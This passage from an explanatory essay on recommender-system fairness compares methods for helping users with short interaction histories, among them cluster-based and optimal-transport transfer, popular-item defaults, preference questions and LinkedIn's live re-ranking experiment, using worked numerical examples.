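Worst-case training minimizes the highest error, which is Gita's under both settings, so it picks the first. Hugo's error is then ten times as high as under the second, for an improvement that Gita would probably never notice. The developer could instead compare each person's error with the lowest error possible for that person. The largest avoidable error is 0.28 under the first setting and 0.01 under the second, so this rule picks the second. To apply it, developers need to estimate the lowest error possible for people with short records, which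 they could do by training a separate model for them.

Han and colleagues make a different criticism of S-DRO, a method that trains a recommender to reduce its errors for data-poor users. They argue that it cannot help these users much because it still has so little data on them. Giving a user's two ratings a hundred times as much weight adds no information about what the user likes, and it may make the model fit the noise in those ratings more closely.

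### Learning from similar heavy users

Han and colleagues propose to fill in the missing information from data-rich users with similar histories. Their method begins by finding a cluster of such people for each data-poor user. It draws a network that contains the data-poor user and every data-rich user, and links each pair with a strength equal to the number of items both have interacted with. Each person i then gets a weight x_i, and the method updates all the weights repeatedly:

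new x_i = x_i × (Bx)_i / (xᵀBx)

Here B is the table of link strengths, adjusted so that the final cluster includes the data-poor user. The formula raises the weight of people linked to the current cluster more strongly than average and lowers everyone else's. The final cluster is a group of people who have a lot in common with each other and with the data-poor user.

During training, the method penalises the distance between the data-poor user's vector and the vectors of the people in the cluster. This pulls the user's vector towards theirs, much as Gita's best estimate moves towards the average taste, but here the average comes from people who seem to resemble the user.

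The method can pick the wrong people. In the invented film service, suppose only Ana and Dev count as data-rich. Eve has played one film, Casablanca, which Dev has also played and Ana has not, so the method pulls Eve towards Dev. Dev's other three films are all science fiction. Carla is a better match by cosine similarity and would lead Eve to Notting Hill, but her record is too short for her to be in the cluster. Counting shared items also favours the heaviest users, because someone who has watched 2,000 films shares at least a few with almost everyone.

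Han and colleagues report that their method produced a smaller gap and better overall quality than re-ranking or S-DRO with all four recommenders they tried. According to the *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) for this method, each user had one test item, so neither group had more chances to score, which was an improvement on Li and colleagues' test design. However, the researchers chose that item at random and ranked it against only 99 others, which can misrepresent how recommenders compare on a full catalogue. Data-rich users made up only 5% of users, so overall quality could have improved even if their recommendations got worse. Many of the data-poor users also weren't very short of data, since about half of the Epinions users in the study had at least 30 interactions, well past the point where extra history usually stops making much difference.

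A second method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. If C_ij is the distance between data-poor user i and data-rich user j, and T_ij is the share of the matching that pairs them, the basic problem is to

minimise Σ_i Σ_j T_ij C_ij

while giving every data-poor user an equal share of the matching, and every data-rich user too. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Intra- and Inter-group Optimal Transport for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, apply the technique both within groups and between them. They aim to make up for data-poor users' sparse records and to reduce the difference in how well the model learns about the two groups.

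In the basic version of the problem, equal shares stop a few very heavy users from serving as the model for everyone, but they can also force bad matches. Suppose two light users both like comedies, while one heavy user likes comedies and the other likes documentaries. Matching each light user to the nearest heavy user would pair both with the comedy fan, but equal shares require half of the matching to go to the documentary fan. This could be a problem for recommenders because data-rich users more often have unusual tastes.

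The 2024 paper also proposes a measure of unfairness that, unlike UGF, is meant not to reward a system for serving both groups badly.

Transferring information this way need not harm data-rich users, since the system can still use their histories. It may still change their recommendations slightly, because all users share the same item vectors. To check whether the change harms them, researchers need to report recommendation quality for each group before and after it, as Li and colleagues did for re-ranking.

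### Better models and popular defaults

A developer may be able to help data-poor users more by replacing the recommender than by re-ranking its lists. On the Epinions data, re-ranking WMF's lists gave data-poor users an NDCG of 2.46% and data-rich users 4.17%. Without re-ranking, NeuMF gave them 4.29% and 8.65%. NeuMF is better for both groups, but the gap between them is 4.4 points instead of 1.7, so a developer who looked only at the gap would choose the system that is worse for both groups.

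On Epinions, even a list of popular items gave data-poor users an NDCG of 2.88%, a third more than WMF did. A service that used WMF could therefore show popular items to data-poor users without changing data-rich users' lists. That would help data-poor users more than re-ranking did. On Last.fm, however, the popular items scored slightly below WMF for data-poor users, and VAECF scored almost twice as high as either, so a service would have to test the popular list on its own users.

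Researchers seldom make comparisons of this kind. Boratto and colleagues complain that papers on fairness methods usually show only that a method is better than doing nothing. In their survey of fairness research, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2023) exclude methods that balance quality between users with many and few interactions. They think such methods belong with research on cold start and inactive users, and that researchers should compare them with methods from that field. This seems right even if one regards the gap as unfair, since there is no reason to prefer a fairness method if an ordinary cold-start method would help data-poor users more.

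Recent recommenders have improved results for people with short histories without harming those with longer histories, who gained even more. In the 2026 comparison on six Amazon datasets, OneChord's NDCG was 6.6% higher than its predecessor's for people with up to five past interactions and 12.8% higher for those with 11 to 20. LESSRec showed a similar pattern.

Larger gains for data-rich users can narrow or widen the gap, depending on which group had higher scores before. In the OneChord comparison, people with short histories already had higher scores, so the larger gains for people with long histories narrowed the gap. The same pattern of gains would widen the gap on a service where data-rich users already had higher scores.

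Language models may be less able to make up for missing data about users than about films. A model trained on text about films can identify Casablanca and Notting Hill as love stories, even if few people on the service have watched both. This helps it recommend films for which it has few records. But it doesn't help it determine whether Eve played Casablanca for the romance, for Humphrey Bogart or for a school essay. A longer history would help settle that, and the language-model recommender R2Rank improved steadily as it was given more of each person's history.

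Data about users' activity elsewhere can help more. Adding main-feed activity to the ad-ranking system described earlier most improved results for people with almost no ad history, without worsening them for people with the longest histories. However, using this additional data reduces users' privacy.

### Asking users what they like

A service can also ask people directly. Suppose that, in the estimation example with very many users, the service asks Gita and Hugo five questions each, and each answer is as informative as a rating. The earlier formula then gives these errors:

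| | Before | After five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gita (2 observations) | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Hugo (200 observations) | 0.020 | 0.019 |

Gita's error falls by nearly half, while Hugo's barely changes. A service can therefore ask only its light users, which helps them without changing anyone else's list. People who have turned off tracking can benefit too, because they choose what to reveal.

The difficulty is finding questions that people can answer. In the MovieLens pilot described earlier, people had seen only about one in thirty of the films that divided opinion most. If 60% of newcomers have seen a popular film, a question about it gets an answer about 18 times as often. It therefore yields more information on average, unless an answer about a divisive film is at least 18 times as informative.

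In the simulation of data minimisation described earlier, however, asking about popular films produced a much larger gap between men and women after one round than asking about mostly random films. This may be because men supply most of the ratings and so largely determine which films are popular. A service could ask about films that are popular within several different groups, or offer genres and moods as well as titles. It could also let people skip the questions, since a long sign-up does not help those who leave partway through.

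Some recommendations depend less on a person's taste than on the situation. A restaurant app can use someone's location and the current time to leave out places that are closed or an hour away. This is as useful on the first visit as on the hundredth. The time of day is much less useful for predicting which films a person will enjoy.

### LinkedIn's live test

Most of these results come from offline tests, but *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) describes a live experiment on LinkedIn's system for suggesting people to connect with. Infrequent members appeared less often in the system's training data as people to recommend, so the model could underrate them. They would then receive fewer invitations, leaving the next model with even less data about them.

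The researchers wanted infrequent and frequent members who were equally likely to attract an invitation to have the same chance of a high place on the list. Formally, among the people who receive an invitation when the system suggests them, the distribution of scores should be the same in both groups:

P(score ≤ t | infrequent, invited) = P(score ≤ t | frequent, invited) for every t

To achieve this, they replaced each person's score with the share of invited people in the same group who scored lower. Suppose an infrequent member scores 0.30, higher than 80% of invited infrequent members, and a frequent member scores 0.50, higher than 60% of invited frequent members. Their new scores are 0.80 and 0.60, so the infrequent member now ranks above the frequent one.

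People near the bottom of a list get fewer invitations because fewer viewers notice them. The method corrects for this by giving more weight to invitations from lower places. If a place produces a quarter as many invitations as first place would for the same person, each invitation from that place counts four times. Nandy and colleagues estimated the new scores from two weeks of data and applied them to the top 100 candidates for each list. The method learns from responses to past recommendations, so it doesn't need the answers that Li and colleagues' re-ranker apparently had.

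They also tried a stricter version, called equalised odds, which requires equal distributions among people who were not invited as well.

| Change for infrequent members | Invited people only | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent to them | +5.72% | +2.77% |
| Invitations they accepted | +4.85% | +2.26% |

Neither version had a statistically significant effect on frequent members. This is the best evidence that re-ranking can help less active people on a working service without much harm to others. But a small loss could have gone unnoticed. If frequent members received ten times as many invitations as infrequent ones, a fall of less than 0.6% for frequent members would have cancelled out the 5.72% gain for infrequent ones.

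Nandy and colleagues' simulation suggests how one group can gain places on the lists without the other losing any invitations. In it, one group's scores were much higher than its slightly better response rate justified. Correcting them put more suitable people at the top, so the total number of positive responses rose. Re-ranking can therefore help one group with little or no loss to the other when it corrects a mistake in the original scores. When the scores are already as accurate as the data allows, re-ranking can only shift quality from one group to another or reduce it.

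The experiment was about being recommended, where members compete for scarce places on other members' lists. The results don't show whether infrequent members saw better suggestions on their own lists.

### When fairness to items falls on newcomers

A service may also guarantee less popular items some exposure, to be fair to the people who supply them. This can make recommendations worse for data-poor users, even if nobody intends it.

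Suppose a service recommends one of two films to each of its 1,000 users. Each user values their preferred film at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and 90% prefer the first film. The service has data showing which film each of its 800 long-standing users prefers, and 80 of them prefer the second. It has no data on the 200 newcomers. Without a guarantee, it shows all newcomers the first film, and 20 of them get the one they like less.

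Now suppose the service must show the second film to 200 people. It can start with the 80 known fans, but it needs 120 more. Showing the film to a long-standing user who prefers the first one loses 0.8. For a newcomer, the system's best estimates are 0.82 for the first film and 0.18 for the second, so the expected loss is 0.64. A system that minimises the total loss therefore chooses 120 newcomers, 108 of whom prefer the first film. Another 8 newcomers prefer the second film but are still shown the first, so 116 of the 200 newcomers now get the wrong film, up from 20. Every long-standing user still gets the right one.

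Real services may avoid much of this. The trial recommender for new research papers described earlier did so on average. It had some information about every user and far more than two items to choose from, which makes it easier to find an obscure item that suits a particular person.

A developer who finds such an effect could apply the guarantee separately to newcomers and long-standing users, so that a fifth of each group sees the second film. In the example, the number of newcomers who get the wrong film would fall from 116 to 52. But 80 long-standing users would also get the wrong film, raising the total from 116 to 132.
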